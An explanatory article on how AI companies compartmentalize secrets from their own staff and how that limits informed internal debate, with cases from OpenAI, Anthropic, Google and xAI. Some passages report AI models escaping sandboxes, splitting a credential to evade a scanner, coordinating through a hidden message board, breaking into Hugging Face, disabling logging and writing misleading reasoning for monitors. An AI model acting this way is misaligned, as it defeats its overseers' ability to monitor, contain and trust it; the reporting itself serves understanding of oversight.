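# Compartmentalization inside AI companies and its effect on internal debate about strategy

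## What does compartmentalization mean inside an AI company?

Compartmentalization means dividing an organization's confidential information so that each member can see only some of it. Intelligence agencies have long worked this way. Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), now do it too, mainly because they worry about spies, leakers and rivals. But people inside these companies also argue about what to build, release, sell, sign or stop (called "strategic debate" below), and compartmentalization limits the facts they can use in those arguments.

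In a hypothetical case, Lena is an engineer at an AI company that plans to release a new model in two weeks. She tells her director that she thinks the company rushed the testing. The director answers that the model passed every test on the release checklist, which is true. Neither knows about a serious fault that a small team found the week before. On tasks that run for many hours, the model sometimes switches off the logging that records its actions. The team told the chief executive and one vice president, and is not allowed to tell anyone else. The company records Lena's objection and overrules it. Nobody has lied to her or told her to keep quiet, but she can make only a general complaint about haste because the colleagues who have specific evidence for it can't share it.

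It's also possible that the team has already fixed the fault, or that the chief executive has privately decided to postpone, and Lena is losing credibility by opposing a plan that no longer exists. Informed dissent is an objection by someone who knows the facts behind the decision, and in either case Lena doesn't know them.

### Keeping facts from colleagues

The US government, in the glossary of its standards agency NIST, defines compartmentalization as a "nonhierarchical" grouping of information that controls access more finely than classification levels alone. Compartments divide information independently of ranked levels such as Top Secret, so two people cleared to the same level can know different secrets, and a junior researcher may know something that a senior one doesn't.

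Access is usually decided by need-to-know, which means a person receives information only if their assigned work requires it. Under the definitions in NIST's *need-to-know* entry, an authorized holder of the information makes that judgment, not the person asking for it. Arguing about whether the company should release a model is hardly ever anyone's assigned work, so a manager who applies the rule correctly will turn away an employee who wants information in order to join that debate.

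In AI companies, a "tent" is the group of employees who may know about and discuss a given project, and admitting someone is called "reading them in." OpenAI's project tents became public knowledge through a 2025 Financial Times story, which The Decoder summarized in *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the reason for compartmentalization in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. If everyone in a company of 1,000 people knows every secret, he said, the company is certain to have a leaker and a spy. Anthropic had found changes to model design that make training more efficient, which it calls compute multipliers because they have the same effect as owning more computers. It shared each multiplier only with the people who needed it, so very few employees could leak all of them, though more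 could leak one. Amodei called this "the standard compartmentalization strategy" and compared it to how intelligence services and resistance cells operate.

That remark helps to separate compartmentalization from three things that people often confuse with it. The first is ordinary confidentiality, which lets all 1,000 people at a company know something but forbids them to tell outsiders. A company that compartmentalizes expects this rule to fail, so it also restricts who knows the information internally. The second is a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that restricts what people may say about what they know but doesn't stop their colleagues from knowing it too. The third is unpublished research. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a 2025 research agenda, observes that companies increasingly leave their technical insights unpublished for commercial reasons. This is evidence of growing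 secrecy toward the public but weak evidence of secrecy between colleagues, since every employee may still be able to read an unpublished method on an internal page.

A company can do all four at once, and the first three usually occur together. Only compartmentalization keeps facts from insiders who might object. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with attempts to plant hidden behavior in models, suggests giving each stage of training-data filtering to a separate team, one catching spam and another catching hidden messages, so that no disloyal insider understands the complete pipeline. This also means that nobody on those teams can judge whether the filter as a whole is good enough. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that the practice "has downsides."

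### Five kinds of secret

How much a restriction hurts debate depends on what it hides. AI companies hold at least five kinds of secrets that matter for strategy, which differ in who would want them and which arguments depend on them.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay from 2024, describes a finished model as just "a large file on a computer," and whoever copies the file has the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists amateur hackers and nation-states among those who might try, and warns that a thief could remove the safeguards. A rival can also get part of the way without the file by distillation, which means training its own model on the answers of someone else's. Staff can debate nearly everything without access to the weights, because reading billions of numbers wouldn't help them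 decide whether to release the model. But they do need an honest account of how well the company guards the file, because anyone who argues that the company should not train a more dangerous model until it can protect it is relying on that account. Amodei gave one in the 2023 interview when he said that if a state made stealing Anthropic's weights its top priority, it would succeed.

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method for training or running models, often short enough to remember or to describe in conversation. Amodei spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, published as CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Rival companies and foreign governments could both benefit from obtaining such secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a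 study from the research organization RAND, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Someone who steals the methods could skip years of that work. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites a former Google engineer's conviction for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including hardware designs and training software, for China's benefit. Security specialists call this an insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or misuses what they can reach.

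Two strategic questions depend on algorithmic secrets. The first is how long the company's lead will last, and so whether it can slow down without losing it. The second is how soon the next jump in capability will come. An employee who has not heard of a new method may get both wrong. But she could argue well enough if she knew roughly how large the gain was, even without seeing the few lines of code that produce it.

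There is less room for that sort of compromise with the capabilities of unreleased models, because what employees need to know for the debate is more or less what the company is keeping secret. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a story for Axios, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. According to Mills's sources, people at both companies were debating whether to stop releasing their best models and keep them for internal deployment, and whether to train new ones at all. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it ever releases the model. (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, use the term a little more narrowly, for systems available only to the developer.) An Anthropic spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson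 may be right, but to judge that, an employee needs to know what the model can do and what the company already uses it for. Investors would like to know the same things, and so would competitors, because this information shows what is achievable and worth pursuing.

Lena's case belongs in the category of incidents and test results. An attacker could use a record of what went wrong to find weaknesses, and a regulator or rival could use it against the company. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) proposes that companies send details of their defenses against insiders to regulators in confidence, because a malicious insider could exploit a public summary. Companies also need incident records and test results to decide whether a model is ready to release, whether its safeguards work, and whether training should stop. Mills's sources described models that were difficult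 or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some that wrote out misleading "cover story" reasoning for the people monitoring them. Someone who has read such results will argue about a release date differently from someone who hasn't. A bad test result is also embarrassing, and colleagues without access can't tell whether it is being withheld for that reason or because it is sensitive.

The last kind is deals and plans, such as contracts, acquisitions, political spending, and negotiations with governments. The other side in a negotiation would gain from seeing these early, and so would competitors bidding for the same customer. These plans raise arguments about whom the company should work for and on what terms, which can matter a good deal. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), also from Axios, reported that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to strike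 a deal with the Pentagon. At OpenAI, president Greg Brockman dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticized. Staff can influence a plan like that only if they hear about it before it is final.

### Four conditions for informed dissent

Informed dissent can be broken into four conditions, though this framework is this reference's own and not an industry standard. The employee has to know that a decision is pending, know the relevant facts, have permission to discuss those facts with others who know them, and have a route to whoever decides. Asking only whether a company's staff are "free to disagree" is too coarse for Lena's case, because she was free to disagree.

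One restriction can take away any one of these and leave the rest alone. Four variations on Lena's case show how.

| What the company restricts | Condition that Lena loses | Where that leaves her |
|---|---|---|
| It tells only a launch group that release is two weeks away | Knowing that a decision is pending | She has read about the fault, can discuss it with the testers and can write to the chief executive, but assumes there are months to fix it |
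| It lets only the test team see the results | Knowing the relevant facts | She knows the date and has the chief executive's ear, and can offer only a general worry about haste |
| It lets her read the results but not discuss them with anyone | Discussing the facts with others who know them | She can object in time, but can't check her reading with the testers or learn that a second team saw the same fault |
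| Its release committee accepts no comments from outside | A route to whoever decides | She and the testers agree about the fault and know the date, and the committee never hears from them |

The third condition, whom Lena talks to, matters even if she has the facts and a route to the top. She may have misread the facts, and a colleague could point that out. Sometimes, too, the case against a release becomes clear only when people combine facts that each of them holds alone. Psychologists have studied this situation in the laboratory as the "hidden profile."

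The framework also helps in interpreting what companies say about themselves. "We have a lot of debate inside OpenAI, and that's a good thing," a spokesperson told Curi. Curi's examples suggest that this is true. Such debate shows that people there talk and that some of them reach the leadership, but not how many of them have seen the test results.

Meeting all four conditions does not guarantee that anyone speaks. Lena might know everything and have every permission, but still say nothing because she fears for her job. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, when fear of punishment keeps people silent about things they are allowed to discuss. It needs separate treatment because the remedy is different. Giving more people access to a restricted project does not help those who are afraid to talk about it.

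### What the evidence looks like

There is little direct evidence about this. Stix and colleagues, who work mostly at the safety research group Apollo Research, acknowledge a "significant information gap" about how companies use their own models internally, and it is even harder to find out who knows what within a company.

Some evidence comes from the companies. Amodei's account of compute multipliers is first-hand and fairly specific, but it is three years old, and he declined to give more detail for fear of helping an adversary. Some comes from security research, which mostly describes what a company ought to do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central organizing principle for protecting algorithmic secrets and set out five levels of it, but say only that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels. Other facts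 emerge from disputes, though usually incompletely. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken a "deep level of trust." Without knowing what the information was, an outsider can't tell whether this was ordinary security enforcement or something that should worry their former colleagues. Experiments on group decisions and the history of earlier secret projects are much better documented, but they don't cover AI companies.

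That leaves the press, which relies heavily on unnamed insiders. They have good reasons to stay anonymous, but their accounts tend to become exaggerated as others repeat them, as happened with Mills's story. Mills cited more than two dozen "sources familiar with the internal debates" and made clear that some of them worked outside the two companies. The same day, *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026), by the AI critic Gary Marcus, described them as "dozens of employees." Two days later, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) described them as "more than two dozen OpenAI and Anthropic employees." It also attributed the complaint that bosses are out of touch to all 24 sources, where Mills had credited it to "multiple" employees. Mills's original headline, which spoke of employees' fears, made the sources easier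 to misdescribe. A reader who found all three articles might take them for independent reports, but the other two are based on Mills's.

The account of OpenAI's tents has the same weakness. The Decoder and SiliconANGLE (2025) both repeated it from the Financial Times. The most quoted line, that "you either had everything or nothing," comes from one unnamed person.

Compartmentalization is harder to report on than most subjects because it limits what witnesses can know. An employee outside a tent can say that she felt shut out, but not what she missed or whether it would have changed her mind. The people inside could say what she missed, but they have the most to lose by talking. So when employees tell Mills that executives have lost touch with the risks, they may be right, but they may also lack information that the executives have.

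## What do AI companies keep from their own staff, and how?

Hiding a project from colleagues takes more work than hiding it from the public, because colleagues share offices, chat channels and computers with the people on the project. Outsiders know more about OpenAI's methods than about any other AI company's. Press reports describe its project tents, and its own safety documents describe how it controls access to models. Together they cover most of the steps, though not the full rules. The steps are easiest to follow in the example of a made-up company.

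### How to hide a project from colleagues

Suppose that Lena's company starts work on a new kind of model and doesn't want most of its staff to know.

A company may give a confidential project a meaningless code name, such as Juniper. Other employees will still come across traces of the work, such as a calendar entry or a large bill for computing time, but they will learn little beyond the fact that a project exists. OpenAI used the code name "Strawberry" for o1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering.

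A manager then draws up an access list of the people in the tent. When Lena's colleague Tom joins, someone already on the list reads him in by explaining what Juniper is and whom he may discuss it with. An administrator opens the project's folders, code and chat channels to his account. People who aren't on the list can't find them by searching. OpenAI's tents closed off code, data and conversations between teams, according to SiliconANGLE.

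Conversation is the hardest of these to control. McKay reports in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that only employees cleared for Strawberry could discuss it in OpenAI's communal spaces. Under a rule like that, Tom can't mention Juniper over lunch unless he knows that everyone else at the table is cleared for it. Giving the team its own room behind a fingerprint scanner is simpler, and OpenAI now has such scanners in parts of its offices.

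The company can also isolate its computers. An air-gapped machine has no connection to outside networks, so nobody can send files from it over the internet. Under a "deny-by-default" policy, the remaining machines can make only the internet connections that someone has approved.

Finally, OpenAI logs who opens what. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company complies with California and European Union law, lists detailed logging among the protections for unreleased model weights, along with multi-party approval, which means that one person's permission isn't enough. OpenAI also screens its employees and contractors and monitors its systems for unusual activity that might point to an insider threat.

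The access list affects debate far more than the air gap or the fingerprint scanner does. Lena can argue about Juniper's release without entering the room where the team works, but if she isn't on the list, she may not know about the release at all. Whoever controls the list in effect chooses who takes part in that argument, probably while thinking only about leaks.

The rule about conversation also restricts people who have access to the project, since Tom can't ask a friend on another team about a Juniper result he doubts.

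### OpenAI and Strawberry

In April 2023 OpenAI told its employees about a hacker's break-in that it did not disclose to the public or the FBI (Fortune, 2024). Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a technical program manager, responded with a memo warning the board that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. OpenAI fired him in spring 2024 and said the memo had nothing to do with it. Aschenbrenner knew about the breach and had a way to reach the board, so he was able to make an informed objection.

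OpenAI began tightening its security soon afterwards. The main account is a July 2025 Financial Times story about a system that OpenAI called "information tenting". Wilkins writes in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that the system restricted information about algorithms and new products, and where staff could discuss them. The coverage names one tent, Strawberry, as an example.

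An unnamed insider complained that staff "either had everything or nothing". The problem was that the clearances were too coarse. Suppose an engineer at Lena's company needs to know only how much computing power Juniper will use next month. If clearance is all or nothing, his manager must either tell him the whole secret or leave him to guess. A manager who worries about leaks will often leave him to guess.

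The same person said that OpenAI later loosened the rules, so that "more people are being read in on the things they need to be" without learning about other things. This probably made work easier, but it's less clear that it helped anyone argue about strategy, because what people "need" to know presumably still depends on their assigned tasks. It may also have left more employees knowing one piece each, with few able to put the pieces together.

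The complaints that reached the press were about getting work done. SiliconANGLE reports that tenting slowed development and made it harder for teams to work together, and City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that it frustrated some teams. Neither mentions anyone who wanted to object to a decision and couldn't. The reporting doesn't show whether people who wanted to object kept quiet, didn't know what they were missing, or had no trouble objecting.

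The outlets also differ on other details, although all of them were summarizing the same article. SiliconANGLE says that OpenAI had air-gapped "portions" of its infrastructure. Wilkins writes that the company's computers in general are cut off from the wider internet. Wilkins also describes office airlocks like those of an industrial cleanroom, which the other outlets don't mention. City AM says OpenAI developed Strawberry and other sensitive projects in isolated offline environments, while the others report the tent and the offline systems as separate measures. The narrowest and safest reading is that Strawberry had a tent, some systems were offline, and the rest needed approval to connect to the internet.

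Much about the tents is unknown, including how many there were, how many people each held and who approved new members. The coverage also doesn't show whether OpenAI used tents for test results, security incidents or business deals, which would matter more to Lena than the recipe for o1.

### What came before DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with OpenAI's. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and DeepSeek has not commented. The Decoder presents the new security measures as OpenAI's response.

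Tenting at OpenAI began too early to be a response to DeepSeek's release. OpenAI developed o1 in 2024, so the Strawberry tent and the rule about where staff could discuss it both came before the release. McKay dates the first changes to summer 2024. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, which reproduces the opening of the Financial Times article, also describes an effort that began in 2024 and sped up after January 2025. It quotes a person close to the security team as saying that the DeepSeek episode had made OpenAI "much more rigorous".

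The other measures are harder to date. OODA Loop dates stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff to the "recent months" before July 2025, so at least some of that tightening probably followed DeepSeek. The coverage gives no separate starting dates for the fingerprint scanners, the offline systems or the deny-by-default policy.

OpenAI said it was not reacting to any specific incident. This is compatible with the insiders' account, since a program can begin for general reasons and speed up after a shock. In a statement quoted by City AM, a spokesperson said only that the company is "investing heavily" in security and privacy, and neither confirmed nor denied that the tents exist.

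The order of events is evidence of what the tents are for. Distillation requires only a model's answers, so restricting what employees know does nothing to stop it, and the tents would have been an odd response to DeepSeek. They make more sense as a way to prevent leaks by staff, which OpenAI had reason to worry about before anyone there was worried about DeepSeek.

### Anthropic and the other companies

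Anthropic restricted what its staff could know about a year before the changes at OpenAI. In 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had introduced limits on who knew about its compute multipliers "over the last few months". Anthropic was small then, and Amodei compared its security with that of "most 150 person companies". He also urged competitors to do the same. He said Anthropic might gain a little when a rival's designs leaked, but that such leaks were good for nobody in the long run.

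Anthropic's limits applied to each multiplier separately from the start. OpenAI seems to have reached something similar only after its everything-or-nothing period.

Anthropic's staff are known for arguing freely on Slack, the workplace chat system. Keeping an algorithmic secret from them need not hinder that debate, but restricting access to test results or details of negotiations in the same way would. Amodei didn't say whether the company did this, and Anthropic has grown a great deal since he spoke.

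The same accounts contain very little about Google DeepMind or Meta's superintelligence group. The trade-secret theft by a former Google engineer doesn't show how widely Google shared those secrets internally. Wilkins suggests that OpenAI may have tightened security because Meta was hiring away its researchers, reportedly with signing bonuses as high as nine figures, but even if so, that isn't evidence about Meta's own rules. The accounts don't mention Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, or Elon Musk's xAI. Any of the four could be as strict as OpenAI or much more open, so the lack of information about them isn't a sign of openness.

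### Restricting models and restricting people

Reports about security at AI companies often list limits on models alongside limits on employees. In August 2026, for example, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* described OpenAI as tightening "sandboxing, network access, and permissions". A sandbox is an isolated virtual computer on which a model can run code without affecting anything else. If OpenAI disconnects a sandbox from the internet, the model inside it can do less, but staff don't lose any information they could use in internal debate. They may learn more if the company also starts recording what the model tries to do. The article doesn't specify whether "permissions" refers to models, people or both.

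OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows only authorized personnel to have what the company calls "interface access" to the parameters of unreleased models. The company regularly reviews that access, monitors it and limits the rate of use. Employees without it can learn what a model does only from other people's accounts.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one such case, in which the company let some employees use an internal model that could work on a problem by itself for very long periods. The model was very useful and disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture, but it also got around restrictions. In one test, its instructions were to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then published them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. On another task, a scanner blocked it from using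 a security credential, so it split the credential into two pieces and put them back together later.

OpenAI paused employees' access to the model, built a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of one action at a time, and then restored limited access. It did this for safety, and no one has shown that it wanted to keep staff ignorant. But employees who can't use a model also can't discover its faults, and these faults were found only because people were using it. OpenAI later published both examples. So a company can restrict the use of a model and still be open about what the model did, and that openness matters more for Lena's purposes.

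### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal OpenAI test of the models' hacking abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's version of events.

The test used many agents, copies of a model that each worked on a separate task. OpenAI had not meant them to reach the internet or communicate with one another. But during earlier training, agents had found ways to do both. From May 12 they left each other messages in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and on May 26 one of them used Artifactory to reach the internet.

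In late May, an internal team at OpenAI noticed agents' message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On July 4, heavy traffic from the agents crashed Artifactory, and the company opened a security incident the next day, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't know the message board existed. The security team closed some of the holes and rebuilt Artifactory, which happened to erase the board, and OpenAI resumed its tests. By July 8, the agents had made a new board. From July 10, they used login credentials they had found exposed online, along with previously unknown software flaws, to get into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on July 19, and the company connected it to Hugging Face a day later.

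For more than a month, one team at OpenAI had seen a warning sign that the leaders of the July response didn't know about. This resembles Lena's situation, except that here the people in charge lacked the facts.

The evidence does not show that compartmentalization caused the failure. OpenAI attributes it to weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings, and says it is still reviewing the practices involved. The same gap would have resulted from a rule against telling other teams or from a team not passing the finding on because it thought it was minor. In the second case, looser secrecy rules would not have helped.

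Most of the changes OpenAI made afterwards restrict models, and none of those described here withhold information from employees. OpenAI built more isolated sandboxes and cut off more of their routes to the internet. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the company had stopped some of its training. OpenAI also expanded its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning, which eWeek reports adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18. According to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without live internet access and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

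A few changes do restrict people. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the internal model that was mainly responsible, and promised tighter control over access to model weights generally. It didn't say how many employees lost access. A model must also pass a safety review before employees can use it outside the research environment. That is a sensible precaution after what happened in July, but until a new model passes, only researchers have direct experience of it. Other employees have to rely on the researchers' reports when they debate whether it should leave the research stage.

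Other changes should spread information. OpenAI promised clearer rules about when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. Automated alerts now go to researchers and security engineers, who are supposed to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to EconoTimes, employees can also flag safety incidents for possible public disclosure, and any disagreement about disclosure goes to the company's Safety Advisory Group. On paper, staff can use this route without their managers' agreement, but only if they have heard of the incident. The *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for notifying "appropriate internal teams" but doesn't specify which teams.

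On the whole, the changes OpenAI announced after July put heavy restrictions on its models but do little to limit what employees can know. The company also published a full technical report on the break-in, so an employee with no special clearance can now learn much more about it than most staff could learn about Strawberry in 2024.

OpenAI was more guarded about letting outsiders talk to its staff. In September 2026 chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the program OpenAI announced on November 16, with assessors from four organizations, was narrower. Apollo Research, one of the four, disclosed that OpenAI had approved in advance a list of employees the assessors could talk to. If anyone else contacts the assessors,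 OpenAI has to be involved before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

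The list restricts employees too. A researcher who isn't on it and has found something worrying can write to the assessors, but can't discuss it with them in any detail without OpenAI knowing. In her criticism, Von Arx mocked the idea of being an "employee" who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved coworkers, which suggests that she thinks real OpenAI employees have more freedom. She is an outsider, so this is weak evidence, but it fits a company that restricts information about particular projects and lets people talk fairly freely about the rest.

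### The measures and the evidence for them

The table leaves out measures that restrict only models.

| Company | Measure | Kind of secret covered | Date | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Tells employees about a compute multiplier only if they need to know | Algorithmic secrets | 2023; current rules unknown | Good for 2023: the chief executive described it himself, without much detail |
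| OpenAI | Puts projects such as Strawberry in tents and limits where staff can discuss them | Algorithmic secrets and unreleased products | 2024, before DeepSeek's release; looser by July 2025 | Fair: unnamed insiders, through one newspaper |
| OpenAI | Fingerprint scanners and offline systems | Mainly model weights and algorithmic secrets | In place by July 2025; starting dates unknown | Fair: the same newspaper report, which other outlets summarize inconsistently |
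| OpenAI | Multi-party approval and logging for weights; only authorized staff can use unreleased models | Model weights; first-hand knowledge of capabilities | In a May 2026 document | Good that the policy exists; little on how the company applies it |
| OpenAI | Limited, paused and partly restored staff access to a long-running model | First-hand knowledge of capabilities | Before July 20, 2026 | Good: a detailed company account, though it doesn't say how many people had access |
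| OpenAI | Tighter access to weights after the Hugging Face break-in | Model weights | August 2026 | Weak: a company statement with no detail about who lost access |
| OpenAI | Safety review before staff can use a model outside research | First-hand knowledge of capabilities | In a November 2026 statement | Fair: a company statement, through a press summary |
| OpenAI | Pre-approved staff contacts and no Slack for outside assessors | Internal discussion, including test results and incidents | November 2026 | Fairly good: one assessor disclosed the contact rule, and a critic described the lack of Slack |
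| Google DeepMind, Meta, Safe Superintelligence, xAI | Not established | Not established | Not established | None either way |

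## What threats does it answer, and does it keep secrets in?

Companies compartmentalize because of four threats: foreign spies, employees who steal, researchers who leave for a rival with a method in their heads, and people who talk to reporters. The secrets at risk differ among these threats. Spies want model weights, which they can use at once, and algorithmic secrets, which could help their country build its own models for years to come. Employees who steal take whatever files their accounts can open. A researcher who changes jobs can remember an algorithmic secret, but not the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Press leaks are mostly about unreleased models, incidents and deals, since few readers would care about a training method.

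### The case for compartments

Security staff worry about break-ins like the one at OpenAI in 2023. According to the New York Times, the hacker got into an online forum where employees discussed their work and copied details about the company's technology, but never reached the systems that held the models. Such a forum is very useful for debate, but this one also let a single intruder read many people's ideas in one place.

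An attacker may not need to touch a computer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 specialists and identified 44 ways to get hold of an unpublished method. The specialists worried most about human routes: bribery, extortion, seduction, spies who apply for jobs, and employees who say too much at conferences. They said an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Encryption can't prevent such leaks, but compartmentalization limits them, because employees can't reveal an idea they never heard and a spy who gets a job learns only what one team knows.

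### Thefts at Google and xAI

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centers. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding began in May 2022 to copy confidential documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turn the notes into PDFs, and upload them to a personal account. Over the next year he uploaded more than 1,000 files.

Google had a system for catching data as it left the network but noticed nothing until December 2023, when Ding uploaded more files while in China. A colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was there. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google found the earlier uploads only at the end of December, after it learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own company.

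A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The seven theft convictions stand, though MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that he is appealing. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the sentence at one year minus a day. The case is therefore good evidence of insider theft but much weaker evidence of state espionage.

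According to the summary in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble." It still went undetected for 19 months, and a theft by a professional would probably have been harder to detect.

The two sides disagreed about whether Google had compartmentalized the documents at all. According to the indictment, only employees whose jobs related to the secrets could see them. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyer told the jury that more than 160,000 employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue and that "no one seemed to know what the system was." The guilty verdict doesn't settle this, because the law requires only reasonable protection of a trade secret, which can be fairly loose.

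If the defense was right, Google had hardly any compartments around these documents, and the case is an argument for having them. Google did have compartments if the prosecutors were right, but Ding had access to them. Narrower ones might still have reduced the loss, because his job included making the graphics chips that Google buys run efficiently, while many of the stolen documents described TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs itself.

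Narrow compartments are harder to create in a young company. Xuechen Li was among the first 20 or so engineers at Elon Musk's xAI and helped build its model, Grok. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) says that Li had access to components across all of the company's technology. It alleges that he copied confidential files to a personal system on July 25, 2025, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling company stock. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

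xAI says that Li admitted the theft in writing with his lawyer present. These are one side's claims, but the court did find xAI likely to succeed against him when it issued a temporary restraining order, according to Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. xAI lists background checks, security training and encrypted laptops among its precautions. None of these stops a trusted engineer who needs to see nearly everything to do his job.

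### Why companies don't leave it to the courts

A company in California, where many AI companies are based, would be unwise to share its methods freely with its staff and rely on suing anyone who takes them to a rival.

Courts in some states can stop a former employee from taking a similar job elsewhere on the theory that they will inevitably use the old employer's secrets. California's courts reject that theory, as a law firm's paper, *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, explains, so the old employer has to show that the new one actually acquired, used or disclosed the secret. This is difficult with AI because even a model's developers can't fully explain how it works, let alone trace one of its abilities to a particular stolen file.

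xAI found this out when it sued OpenAI as well. Eight of its engineers and executives had left for OpenAI at about the same time, and it accused two of them, including Li, of taking source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI described what the employees had done and not what OpenAI had done. OpenAI had in fact withdrawn its offer to Li after the restraining order, so he never worked there. In June Lin dismissed an amended version too. Asking a recruit about past work, she ruled in the decision covered by Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), is not the same as encouraging theft.

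Li allegedly took files, which leave traces, but a researcher who brings a method to a rival from memory leaves almost none. The rival may have used the method for months before the old employer suspects anything, and nobody can make the rival's staff forget it. It therefore makes sense for a company to limit beforehand how many people learn each method.

That argument is much weaker for what Lena needed to know. A competitor has little reason to pay a researcher millions to learn that another company's model switches off its own logging. Reporters and regulators would be interested, but keeping facts from them is a different aim from protecting an invention.

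### RAND's five security levels

Much current discussion of AI security uses a five-level scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. Each level describes the defenses a company would need against an attacker with a given budget and staff.

The 2024 report was about weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended its scale to algorithmic secrets in 2026, and rules about who may know what became much more important. The table shows the size of the attacker at each level and some of the rules the extension adds.

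| Level | Attacker | Limits on what staff know and do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | No formal limits |
| 2 | One professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive research only with people who need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Formal compartments with code words, access lists and their own non-disclosure agreements |
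| 4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Encryption between compartments, limits on travel, false information planted to trace leaks |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Nobody works in two of the top compartments, no remote work on the secrets, possibly housing on site |

Insider threats first appear at level 3, so a company that wants to stop an insider like Linwei Ding needs formal compartments. Such measures improve security, but they also hinder internal debate. At level 4, managers may give employees slightly different false details so that a leaked version identifies the leaker. An employee who knows this can't be sure that a figure she wants to cite in an argument is true. At level 5, someone on one top-secret project couldn't learn enough about another to argue that the company should stop it.

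A company can choose different levels for different assets. Weights can sit on a few locked-down servers, while methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore expect protecting methods to disrupt daily work more, and note that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its methods. That combination is attractive for strategic debate, which requires little access to the weights, because informal need-to-know restricts conversation less than encrypted compartments do.

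The experts mostly agreed that the threat was real and that strong security would have significant drawbacks. They disagreed about whether the benefits of the strictest measures outweigh those drawbacks at a particular company.

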